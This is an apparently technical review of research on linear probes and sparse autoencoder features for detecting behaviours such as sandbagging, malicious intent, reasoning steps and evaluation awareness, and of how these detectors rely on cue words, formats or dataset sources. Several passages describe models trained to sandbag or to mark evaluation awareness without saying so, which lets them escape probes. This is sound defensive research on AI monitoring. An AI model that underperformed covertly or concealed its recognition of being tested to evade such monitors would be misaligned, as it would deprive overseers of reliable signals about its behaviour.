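Researchers can also remove the words that reveal a behaviour and measure how the probe's performance changes, instead of building a text classifier. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) applies this test to three behaviours: sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. The text often contains evidence of the behaviour, such as a system prompt instruction to underperform or reasoning that mentions underperforming. Filtering out these tokens reduced the AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

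The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever putting it into words. For bias, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, compared with 0.89. A score of 0.51 is barely better than guessing, so the sandbagging probes had apparently detected little besides talk about sandbagging. However, the extra training changed the models as well as their text, so the models might represent sandbagging along a different direction, which a new probe could perhaps find.

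In experiments like these, "filtering" can mean leaving out the activations at tokens that reveal the behaviour, or deleting those tokens before the model reads the text. With the first method, attention may already have carried information from those tokens to later ones, where the probe can still use it. The second method prevents this, but it changes the text the model processes and so may change how the model behaves.

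*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports an even larger fall. Its probes detected malicious intent in prompts with an AUROC of 1.0, but the score fell below 0.10 after the researchers removed highly predictive words. They describe such probes as sophisticated keyword counters. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues likewise found that probes for malicious prompts learn trigger words and patterns of instruction.

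A score below 0.10 is a strange result, however, because it is far worse than guessing. It means that the probe ranks most pairs the wrong way round. Reversing the sign of every score s gives

AUROC(−s) = 1 − AUROC(s)

so the same probe turned upside down would score above 0.90. Its scores still separated malicious prompts from harmless ones after the words had gone.

A keyword counter could produce a result like this. Suppose a probe gives two points for "malware" and one for "password". Every malicious test prompt contains "malware" and every harmless one contains "password", so the malicious prompts score 2, the harmless ones score 1, and the AUROC is 1. Deleting "malware" lowers the malicious prompts' score to 0, below all the harmless ones, so the AUROC falls to 0.

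The fall shows that the probe's original rule depended heavily on the deleted words, but not that the activations lost the information or that the model has no representation of intent. In practice, someone would need labelled examples to know that the probe had reversed before they could flip its predictions.

### When the wording is part of the behaviour

Defenders of probes can reasonably reply that the words removed in these experiments may be part of the behaviour, in which case removing them also removes what the probe is supposed to detect.

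When a model reasons in writing, the words it writes become input to its later computation. Writing "No, that's wrong" may therefore be what sends it back to an earlier step. The sentence could be how the model rejects its answer, much as saying "I promise" is how a person makes a promise. If a researcher removes the sentence, there may be no backtracking left to detect. In that case, a probe that correctly answers "not backtracking" will be marked wrong if the researcher keeps the old label.

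The reply also applies when the behaviour is still present after the edit. The shortened text may contain less information about the label, in which case the activations also contain less, by the data processing inequality, and even an ideal probe would do worse. A lower score alone therefore doesn't show whether the probe had relied on a superficial cue or lost legitimate evidence.

One remedy is for people or a strong language model to label the edited text from scratch. If they can still identify the backtracking but the probe can't, the probe relied too much on the removed words. If they can't identify it either, the test was unfair. The abstracts of *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* and *The Illusion of Intent* don't mention relabelling. The first paper partly meets the objection by using models that never verbalise a behaviour, since a model can sandbag without mentioning it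 and the words therefore aren't part of that behaviour.

Researchers can also use unedited text by finding cases where the words and the behaviour don't occur together. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) divides traces at the point where the model has settled on its answer. "Wait" and "but" were among the most common openers of this kind both before and after that point. A probe for real reconsidering should score higher on a "wait" that comes before a change of answer than on one that comes after the model has settled. Researchers would take the labels from the answer, and would need to control for position because settled answers come later in a trace.

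Matching vocabulary works in a similar way. *The Illusion of Intent* reports further weaknesses in ordinary probes when tested on pairs of harmless and malicious prompts that share words but differ in intent. In a small pilot study, training on such pairs helped. For backtracking, suppose a model has just answered 97 and could continue with either "It isn't 97, it's 102" or "It isn't 102, it's 97". Only the first abandons the answer, but both contain the same words, so a word counter must give them the same score. Any success on such pairs has to come from word order and context, and no sentence has to be reworded.

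*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* comes closest to making this comparison for reasoning. Using their existing probes, the researchers compared each target stretch with text that had similar words but a different operation, and with text that had different words but the same operation. For all eight operations, the median result favoured the shared operation over the shared words, although the evidence was statistically clear for only five. On stretches containing vocabulary typical of a competing operation, the probes still had an AUROC of 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B. These probes evidently detect more than a few telltale words. However, the eight operations didn't include checking or backtracking, the behaviours most closely tied to particular words.

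The opposite design keeps the words and removes what the behaviour depends on. Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, studied probes that distinguish answers supported by a set of documents from unsupported ones. On long financial texts, a probe scored 0.97 on a measure of precision and recall when the model read the question, the documents and the answer. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the score's margin over the baseline, even though whether an answer is supported depends on the documents. A researcher could test a probe for checking in a similar way, by showing the model "Let me verify that: 102 − 5 is 97" without the calculation it refers to. A high score would then have to come from the sentence itself, because there would be no earlier result to verify.

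Even activations measured before a model writes a correction can reflect the text that prompted it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that go off topic when researchers steer them and then sometimes correct themselves. Across 146 such episodes, certain sparse autoencoder features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic passage as in comparison episodes without self-correction. In the example that the paper traces in detail, their activity began to change before the model wrote any correction. This could be a sign of the model noticing its mistake, but the off-topic text was already present, and the researchers found that giving a model this text was enough to make it start again. They conclude that the episodes don't require an explanation in terms of an internal state.

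## Adding cue words and paraphrasing: tests of sparse autoencoder features

Researchers can test whether a probe relies on cue words by deleting them, or by adding them to text where the behaviour is absent. The largest test that added cue words used sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in a model's activations that researchers find without labels. Some researchers have linked particular features to reflection or self-correction, as others have done with probes.

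### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few ingredients at a time. It turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers f, then tries to recover x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number f_i is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec, written d_i, is that feature's direction. Training minimises

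‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on one layer of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. The layer's activations have 4,096 numbers per token. An average of about 85 features were active per token, and they accounted for 84.2% of the variance in the activations.

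Each feature's strength is a weighted sum of the activation plus a constant, with negative values set to zero, so a single feature has almost the same form as a linear probe. Unlike a probe, a feature is learned without labels, and a researcher decides afterwards what it means. To find "reasoning features", researchers usually look for features that are stronger on reasoning than on other text. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared features when models solved mathematics problems with and without a prompt to reason step by step. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) keeps only features that make a strategy's keywords more likely, which removes over 99% of the candidates, and ranks the rest by how well they control the model.

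### Features tied to reflective words

Galichin and colleagues started from vocabulary. They compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces with reference solutions to the same problems, and chose ten words that were much more common in the traces and that they associated with uncertainty, reflection or exploration. They then gave each feature a score:

ReasonScore = (share near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

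A feature's share is its average strength divided by the total for all features. "Near" means from two tokens before a word to three after it. H is 1 if the feature is equally strong around all ten words and 0 if it is active around only one, so a feature that detects only "wait" scores poorly.

The researchers examined the text that activated each of the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 matched uncertainty, exploration or reflection. According to the abstract, steering the model with these features raised benchmark performance by 2.2% and lengthened the reasoning traces by 20.5%.

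Both figures come from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, but from different features. Feature 4395 raised accuracy from 93.2% to 95.4%, or 11 more problems, and lengthened traces by about 5%. Feature 16778 lengthened traces by 20.5% and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. The largest gain was on a competition with 30 problems, where feature 61104 raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems. Its traces were slightly shorter, so longer reasoning doesn't explain all of the gains.

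The researchers also used MATH-500 to choose which features to test fully. Only nine of the 46 improved accuracy by at least half a point, which is two or three problems, so some may have qualified by luck. The gains on the other benchmarks are better evidence because those benchmarks weren't used in the selection. However, every feature was compared with the same unsteered results, so if those scores were low by chance, all the features would look better than they are.

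A further experiment suggests that the features detect more than words. Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders on different combinations of model and text and looked for directions similar to those of the 46 features. They found matches for none of the features when the base model read ordinary text, 4% when it read reasoning traces, and 51–60% when the reasoning model read reasoning traces. The base model must also distinguish "wait" from other words when it reads the traces, so a word detector would probably have appeared there too. But training a model to reason could also rotate the direction for a word, as the researchers acknowledge, and the search would then miss the matching word detector in the base model.

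### Three criteria for a genuine feature

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that choosing features by contrast can't separate reasoning from the words that go with it. They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

1. It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much weaker on other text.
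2. It stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
3. It stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

Selection by contrast tests only the first criterion. Ma and colleagues tested the second by inserting words and the third mainly by paraphrasing.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect failures. In a simplified model, an activation during reasoning has two parts:

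h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and a is the cue's strength. The random vector g represents everything that varies between paraphrases of the same reasoning. It is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1, so b² is the average energy of the varied part. The autoencoder has a feature for each of the k directions, so without a penalty it could rebuild h perfectly.

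The sparsity penalty reduces the size of each feature's strength by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue loses only λ/2, because all of its energy is in one direction. The varied part consists of many small numbers, and the penalty removes most of them. Ma and colleagues prove that the average energy left in the varied part is at most

b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

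For example, let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, so that the penalty removes any strength below 0.25. The cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.75. If the varied part covers 16 directions, its typical strength in each is 0.25, and at most 48% of its energy remains. With 100 directions, the typical strength is 0.1 and at most 1.4% of the energy remains.

The theorem is sound, but its conclusion depends on taking v₁ to represent a word, which the mathematics does not require. If a language model had one stable direction for checking, whatever the wording, that direction could replace v₁ and the penalty would preserve it. The theorem therefore describes what happens if a behaviour has no direction of its own, but does not show that any behaviour lacks one. Ma and colleagues describe the theorem's value as motivational.

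This failure can also occur without sparsity. Because g averages to zero, the difference in mean between these activations and activations with neither part is exactly a v₁, so a linear probe that uses this difference as its direction would also find only the cue.

### Inserting a few tokens

Ma and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They took reasoning text from 1,000 mathematics traces and 1,000 traces on general questions, and other text from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. They ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference between a feature's average strength on the two kinds of text divided by its standard deviation, and usually kept the top 100. They tested 22 configurations, which varied in model, layer, set of traces and ranking method.

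For each candidate feature, the researchers found the tokens in the reasoning text on which it was strongest. They then inserted a few of these into passages from the Pile, typically three tokens in a passage of 64. They tried eight methods, such as putting the tokens at the start, scattering them, or inserting two- and three-token phrases. They measured the rise in the feature's strength, again with Cohen's d, and classified the feature by its largest rise. A d of at least 0.8 counted as a large effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.2 as small.

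In the 14 main configurations, 45–90% of the candidates showed at least a small effect. The range across all 22 is 43–96%. Combining the layers and sets of traces for each model gives these results for features ranked by Cohen's d:

| Model | Large effect (%) | Medium or small effect (%) | No clear effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.3 | 29.7 | 33.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.2 | 29.8 | 17.0 |
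| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 35.5 | 32.5 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 43.5 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.7 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5 | 48.0 | 50.5 |

The result is strongest for the Gemma 3 models. In 8 of the 14 main configurations, the inserted tokens raised the candidates' strength, on average, by more than the original difference between reasoning and other text. The two Gemma 2 models had few large effects, so the conclusion that most candidates depend on individual words is weaker for them.

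Taking the largest of eight effects for each feature should produce few false positives. With 500 passages in each group, an insertion that made no difference would reach a d of 0.2 less than once in 1,000 tries, so eight tries would misclassify fewer than 1% of features. A bigger problem is that Ma and colleagues don't report inserting unrelated words for comparison. They recorded each feature's highest strength anywhere in the passage, and almost any odd insertion might raise that a little. That could explain some of the small effects, but hardly the large ones.

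A rise in a feature's activation when cue words are added also doesn't show that the feature responds only to words. The insertion test would reject a feature like Klein's mixed score, which ranks backtracking sentences perfectly but also rises with the cue word. The test shows that words affect a feature, but not how much of its response to real reasoning they explain.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

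Ma and colleagues then examined features that insertion had not clearly affected, taking up to 20 from each configuration. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and passages on which a feature was strongest, and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of text to test the guess:

- **False positives:** text without reasoning that should still activate the feature. A text counted if the feature's strength exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples.
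- **False negatives:** paraphrases of the reasoning that activated the feature most, with the same meaning but different wording. A paraphrase counted if the strength fell below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five of each in every round, and could revise its guess for up to ten rounds. The search stopped early once Gemini had three successes of each kind. Gemini then classified the feature using all the evidence. It judged none of the 248 features from the main configurations genuine, and none of the 126 from the others.

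The approach extends earlier work by two of the same researchers. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* points out that automatic explanations of features tend to be too broad, and exposes these errors with sentences that closely resemble a feature's usual examples.

Some of the counterexamples are convincing. Feature 4010 in Gemma 3 4B was active on arithmetic solutions that began "First, I need to". It was just as active on text about someone needing to wipe a table, but inactive on a paraphrase that added 7 marbles and 2 marbles to get 9 without the phrase. These results suggest that the feature detects the phrase rather than the arithmetic.

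Others are doubtful. One text meant to contain no reasoning, for feature 3810, is about an awkward dinner, and its narrator writes "I need to identify a safe topic of conversation". That is a plan, so a feature for planning should be active on it. The paraphrases can have the opposite problem of losing reasoning they should preserve. In one passage that activated feature 1123, a model described working out what to say about current AI research. The paraphrase begins "Current trends in technology highlight Generative AI as a rapidly advancing field", which keeps the topic but drops the deliberation. A feature that detected deliberation should be inactive on this paraphrase, but the test would count that as a failure. Ma and colleagues don't report having people check whether the paraphrases preserved the reasoning.

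### Could any feature have passed?

The search for counterexamples is adaptive, since Gemini gets feedback on which texts worked before it writes more. Even a good detector might fail if the search went on long enough. If a feature wrongly responds to 5% of the texts Gemini writes as possible counterexamples, the chance that it responds to at least three out of 50 is about 46%.

Most features failed much faster than that, though. The paper gives the number of rounds for 153 features. The search ended in the first round for 31% of them and within two rounds for 75%. The 5% feature would have less than a 0.2% chance of producing three false positives among the first five attempts. If the counterexamples are valid, most of these features readily produce false positives, and the length of the search had little to do with the result. Only three features lasted all ten rounds, and Gemini classified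 those as confounds too.

A more serious weakness is that Ma and colleagues did not run the tests on a feature they already knew to be genuine. Without this positive control, a result of zero out of 248 could mean that the features are bad or that the tests reject every feature, including genuine ones.

Researchers could create a positive control without first finding a genuine feature. They could ask people, or a strong language model that hadn't seen the earlier rounds, to rate how much reasoning each test passage contains, and treat the ratings as a feature's strength. The tests would be fair if the ratings stayed low on the false positives and high on the paraphrases. Otherwise, the problem with the dinner and AI research examples would extend to other test passages.

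The candidate features may also have been poor. Ma and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.667 for one set of top-ranked features, so on average these were only weak detectors of reasoning text. According to the appendix, they also truncated every text to 64 tokens. The opening of a trace usually restates the question or announces a plan, so if they kept the opening, the text would have contained little checking or backtracking, and a feature for checking might never have reached the top 100. This would also help explain why so many of the features responded to phrases such as "First, I need to".

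The results also don't directly refute Galichin and colleagues. Ma and colleagues used Galichin and colleagues' autoencoder for the DeepSeek model, but chose a new list of 100 candidate features from it by comparing reasoning text with the Pile. They don't report how many of the 46 reflection features were on that list. A natural next step would be to run all 46 through the insertion test. Many might fail, because Galichin and colleagues selected them for activating strongly near particular words.

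### A small steering test

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with its three top-ranked features for mathematical reasoning and measured accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Feature strengthened | Competition mathematics (%) | Science questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| 578 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
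| 1053 | 20.0 | 13.6 |

The abstract describes these changes as minimal, but two of the features caused large falls on the science questions. Guessing on those four-option questions would give 25%, so steering with feature 1053 may have stopped the model from giving usable answers. Strengthening these features didn't improve reasoning. But the experiment used one steering strength and no random-direction control, so it can't show whether the features have no role in reasoning or the steering was strong enough to disrupt the model generally. Ma and colleagues treat the experiment as a supplementary check, and don't regard steering results as reliable evidence of what a feature represents.

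### Behaviours spread over many features

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. They don't rule out features that mix a cue with real reasoning, or representations of reasoning that are nonlinear or spread over many features.

This limit is particularly important for linear probes, because a probe can combine many features. Suppose that 20 features each have an AUROC of 0.667 for checking, and that their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. None of them would look like a feature for checking on its own, but a probe that added them together would have an AUROC of about 0.97. The 20 features might also all respond to cue words, in which case their sum would detect cue words very well. The failure of single features therefore doesn't show that probes fail, and each probe needs its own tests.

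### Running the same tests on a probe for checking

For the insertion test, the researcher finds the tokens with the highest average scores in sentences labelled as checking. Suppose these are "wait", "verify" and "check". The researcher inserts them into text with no checking in it, which gives inputs such as:

> wait verify check The ferry leaves at nine and reaches the island before noon.

The researcher also inserts three unrelated words, such as "lamp", "seven" and "green", into a copy of the same sentence. For example, a probe's average score might be 2 for checking and −1 for other text, a gap of 3. If the unrelated words move the average to −0.9 and the cue words move it to 0.6, the cue words account for a rise of 1.5, or half of the gap. Reporting this share is more informative than classifying the probe as token-driven, because it shows how much of the probe's response the words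 alone can produce. Recording the score at the end of the sentence as well as at the inserted words also helps, since the score might rise at "wait" and fall back a few tokens later.

The paraphrase test keeps the check and removes the words that announce it. Suppose a model has just worked out that 102 − 5 is 97, and continues with "Wait, let me double-check: 97 + 5 is 102, so that's right." A paraphrase would be:

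> Adding 5 back to 97 gives 102, which matches.

This sentence still tests the result by reversing the subtraction, so a probe for checking should score it almost as highly as the original. The researcher also needs text that contains the cue but no checking, such as "Wait, let me start with the number of boxes".

An adaptive search is a good way to find the kinds of sentences a probe misclassifies, but not to measure how often it makes mistakes. To measure that, someone should write a few hundred test sentences without seeing the probe's scores, and other people should label them without knowing which are paraphrases. The researcher can then report the probe's AUROC on the whole set, alongside that of a strong language model on the same sentences.

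Both tests use text that someone else wrote, so passing them would show only how a probe responds when a model reads a check. To test the probe on a model's own checks, researchers could prevent the model from writing "wait", "check" and similar words while it solves problems, then find the places where it still recalculates a result.

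## Changing the dataset and the prompt

A probe can also rely on where a text comes from. If every example of checking comes from a mathematics problem and every other example from a history question, a probe can separate the two groups by subject alone. Paraphrasing sentences or inserting cue words won't reveal this, because the subject stays the same. Researchers have to change the dataset or the prompt around each example instead.

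### One dataset for each type of reasoning

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* whether a probe that separates types of reasoning detects the reasoning or the dataset. They took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks and labelled each problem with the type of reasoning assigned to its benchmark. They used LogiQA 2.0, which asks logic questions about a passage, for deduction (applying rules to reach a necessary conclusion). They used ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions, for induction (generalising from observed patterns). They used αNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains two observations, for abduction (finding the best explanation).

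They gave the problems to Qwen3-14B and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove format from the activations. They used a regression to predict each activation from the problem's source, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response, and kept only the part the regression couldn't predict. A new probe trained on what remained was right about 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format explains the whole separation.

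### Why the correction had to give chance

The regression would have produced this result whatever the activations contained. Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so the source and the label carry the same information. The best prediction of an activation from its source is the average for that benchmark, so the remainder is roughly

r = h − (average activation for the benchmark)

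The remainders for deduction, induction and abduction therefore each average zero. When all groups have the same average, logistic regression fits best with every weight at zero, so the probe does no better than chance.

Suppose that one number in the activation is 1 whenever the model is about to use deduction and 0 otherwise. It averages 1 on LogiQA and 0 on the other two benchmarks. Subtracting each benchmark's average makes it 0 on every problem, which removes a perfect signal for deduction along with the format. We therefore can't tell from the fall to chance whether the model represents types of reasoning.

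Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the source may remove real signal. They suggest removing only the option count and response length, but leave this to future work. They did run the original probe on the two benchmarks with four answer options, and it was still nearly perfect, so the number of options isn't the whole explanation. The rest may be format, as the paper's title suggests, but the probe could just as well be separating school science from logic passages by subject matter.

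The probe's perfect score is the best evidence against it. ARC questions probably call for a mixture of reasoning types, as Sahoo and colleagues point out, so a probe for deduction should disagree with some of the labels. A probe that agrees with all 750 is probably detecting which benchmark each question came from. The activations may still contain information about reasoning.

The paper also reports that a classifier using only the number of options scored 33.3%, which looks wrong. Only the abductive problems have two options, so the classifier should get all 250 of those right and half of the other 500 by guessing, for a score of 66.7%. One would expect 33.3% if, for example, the code had recorded the same number of options for every problem. The error wouldn't affect the main result, because the source alone determines the number of options.

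The paper's other two tests are weak. In one, the researchers compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, and the closest description matched the label for 42.5% of problems. They treat this as barely above the 33.3% expected by chance and conclude that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. But with several hundred traces, chance would rarely give more than about 37%, so the reasoning did differ to some extent between labels.

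In the other test, Sahoo and colleagues took problems that the model had got wrong and steered it by adding a difference of means between two reasoning types to its activations. The model then solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, so p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.286. But there were at most 15 problems, so the advantage amounts to about one problem. With only 20 random directions, the chosen one would have had to beat them all to get p below 0.05. The test could easily have missed a real effect, so it can't confirm that the direction has no role in reasoning.

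To fix the regression, researchers would need either a benchmark that contains several types of reasoning or a test on benchmarks left out of the probe's training data. Adding more benchmarks wouldn't fix it if each one still contained a single type.

### Crossing context with format

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has gone further in separating a property from the datasets in which it usually appears. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, and most later studies build on these probes. Each question in their preferred training set asks whether the model is aware of being evaluated, and the probe's direction is the difference between the mean activations for answering yes and for answering no.

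Nguyen and colleagues tested this direction on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as testing and half as deployment (ordinary use). Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. They took this as evidence that the probe doesn't rely on spurious correlations, but they also noticed that the probe gave test-like scores to real users' mathematics questions that resembled benchmark problems.

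Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this weakness with a 2×2 design that varied the prompts' context (evaluation or deployment) and format (benchmark or casual). The deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. A language model rewrote some of them as benchmark questions, for instance with four answer options.

Devbunova first trained a probe in the standard way, to distinguish benchmark questions from casual ShareGPT requests of matched length, and then trained a second, "paired" probe on all four combinations. The table gives the percentage of prompts each probe classified as evaluation, at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B.

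| Prompts | Intended context | Format | Standard probe (%) | Paired probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines of MuTual dialogues | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| ShareGPT requests | Deployment | Casual | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The four cells separate the effects of format and context. The standard probe's result depends almost entirely on format. Changing the format from casual to benchmark raises the percentage by 98.8 points in evaluation prompts and 94.5 points in deployment prompts, an average of about 97. Changing the context from deployment to evaluation raises it by 4.3 points in benchmark format and 0 in casual format, an average of about 2. A formal, academic tone had no effect like that of the benchmark format,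 so the probe was responding to the template rather than the style of the language.

For the paired probe, the averages are about 3 points for format and 96 for context. Format no longer predicts the label in the probe's training data, so giving it weight doesn't help.

### What the paired probe learned

Devbunova concludes that paired training recovers the underlying concept. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) later describes the result as a genuine context signal. The design doesn't establish this, because it separates context from format but not from the prompts' source. Every deployment prompt began as a ShareGPT request, and none of the evaluation prompts did. The paired probe could therefore succeed by recognising the topics that ShareGPT users ask about.

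The probe's perfect score on the MuTual dialogues makes this more likely. They count as evaluation because MuTual is a benchmark, but the opening line of an everyday conversation contains little to suggest a test. Devbunova also ran the probe on 920 new prompts from two safety benchmarks, and it classified none of them as evaluation. That might be because those prompts look like ordinary harmful requests, but one would expect a probe that had learned a general concept of evaluation to classify at least some of them correctly.

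Nayan and colleagues used the same 2×2 prompts to ask models whether each prompt was an evaluation. Over 32 runs with different open-weight models, the best AUROC was 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.491, below chance, because it tended to call anything in benchmark format an evaluation. The models' answers thus follow format much as the standard probe does.

On the other hand, Nayan and colleagues report that probes still work when prompts are reworded. They trained probes on the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested them on rewritten versions of other prompts from it. The AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even where the rewriting had lowered the accuracy of a model's own answers to below chance. They conclude that the internal representation doesn't depend on format. But the dataset's two halves also differ in subject, which rewording doesn't change. The testing prompts are mostly artificial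 questions about the model's situation, while the deployment prompts are real requests.

Larger models may also rely less on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked models to explain why a prompt was or wasn't an evaluation. Models with fewer than 5 billion parameters cited format or artificial-looking details over 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for models with 12 to 14 billion. The explanations models gave may not reflect what determined their answers, but the difference is a reason not to assume that Devbunova's result for an 8-billion-parameter model holds for much larger ones.

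### Labels for what a model recognises

All these studies label a prompt by its source, which doesn't show whether the model recognised it as a test. A benchmark question rewritten from a real request may well look like a test to the model. If it does, the standard probe was right about how the model classified it.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to get labels from the model itself. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, without mentioning this in its reasoning. With a system prompt that identified it as a model with this habit, it marked 99.7% of answers to MMLU (a set of multiple-choice questions), 14.8% of answers to WildChat (a collection of real users' prompts) and only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench (a safety benchmark). If the sign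 is accurate, labelling every HarmBench prompt as one the model believes is an evaluation would be wrong 95% of the time.

Donnelly and colleagues then tested ten linear probes for evaluation awareness. The probes separate datasets or contrasting prompts, but none reliably predicted the model's sign. They had been fitted to the original model so that they couldn't learn what the sign meant. The extra training may have moved the relevant direction, so a probe fitted to the new model might do better.

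Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap. They built probe directions from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe at the best layer separated WildChat prompts from a benchmark on honesty with an AUROC above 0.7. But the probe's score hardly predicted whether a model would say that it was being evaluated. The rank correlation was at most 0.19 at any layer, and random directions often predicted this equally well. More than 93% of the responses contained no sign of evaluation awareness, so the probe had few positive cases to predict.

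### Thirty-six ways to frame the same task

Researchers have used these probe scores to ask whether larger models are more aware of evaluation, with conflicting results. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that scores rose with size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It excluded the Qwen models, which didn't fit the pattern. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included them and found no steady trend. Among the Gemma 2 models, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

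In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) suspected that the wording of the training prompts could explain the disagreement. Noël wrote six ways of telling a model that it was under evaluation and six ways of telling it that it was in ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs. Each pair surrounded the same tasks. For each pair and model, Noël computed a direction as the difference between the mean activations for the two wordings, and tested it on the 400 prompts that Nguyen and colleagues had used.

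The score was the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. These are the scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5, with an evaluation framing in which human supervisors watch the session:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
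| A private chat with an ordinary person | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Evaluation awareness appeared to grow with model size under the agent framing but to shrink in the private chat, so a researcher's conclusion would depend on which prompt they chose. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation between size and evaluation awareness ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

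With only four models, scores that were pure noise would make every correlation between −1 and +1 about equally likely, so a wide range is no surprise. Noël checked for noise by fitting the trends separately on two halves of the test prompts. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.78, which rises to 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller number of prompts in each half. Each framing therefore produces a repeatable pattern in these four models, but four models are too few to show whether the pattern is due to size.

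Noël repeated the experiment on two more model families. On six sizes of Qwen3, the correlations ran from −0.62 to nearly +1, and two thirds were positive. On four sizes of OLMo 2, they ran from −0.84 to nearly +1, and 83% were positive. Changing the framing can reverse the sign in every family, but in OLMo 2 most framings agree.

The directions also depended on the framing. Two directions built from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. For directions built from different pairs of framings, the average was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Some of those pairs share one framing, and Noël's breakdown implies a cosine of only about 0.27 for pairs that share neither. Even 0.27 is far higher than random directions would have in a space with so many dimensions, so the framings do have something in common. Averaging all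 36 directions should increase the common part's share of the squared length from 27% to about 70% on Noël's figures, if the parts specific to each framing are unrelated.

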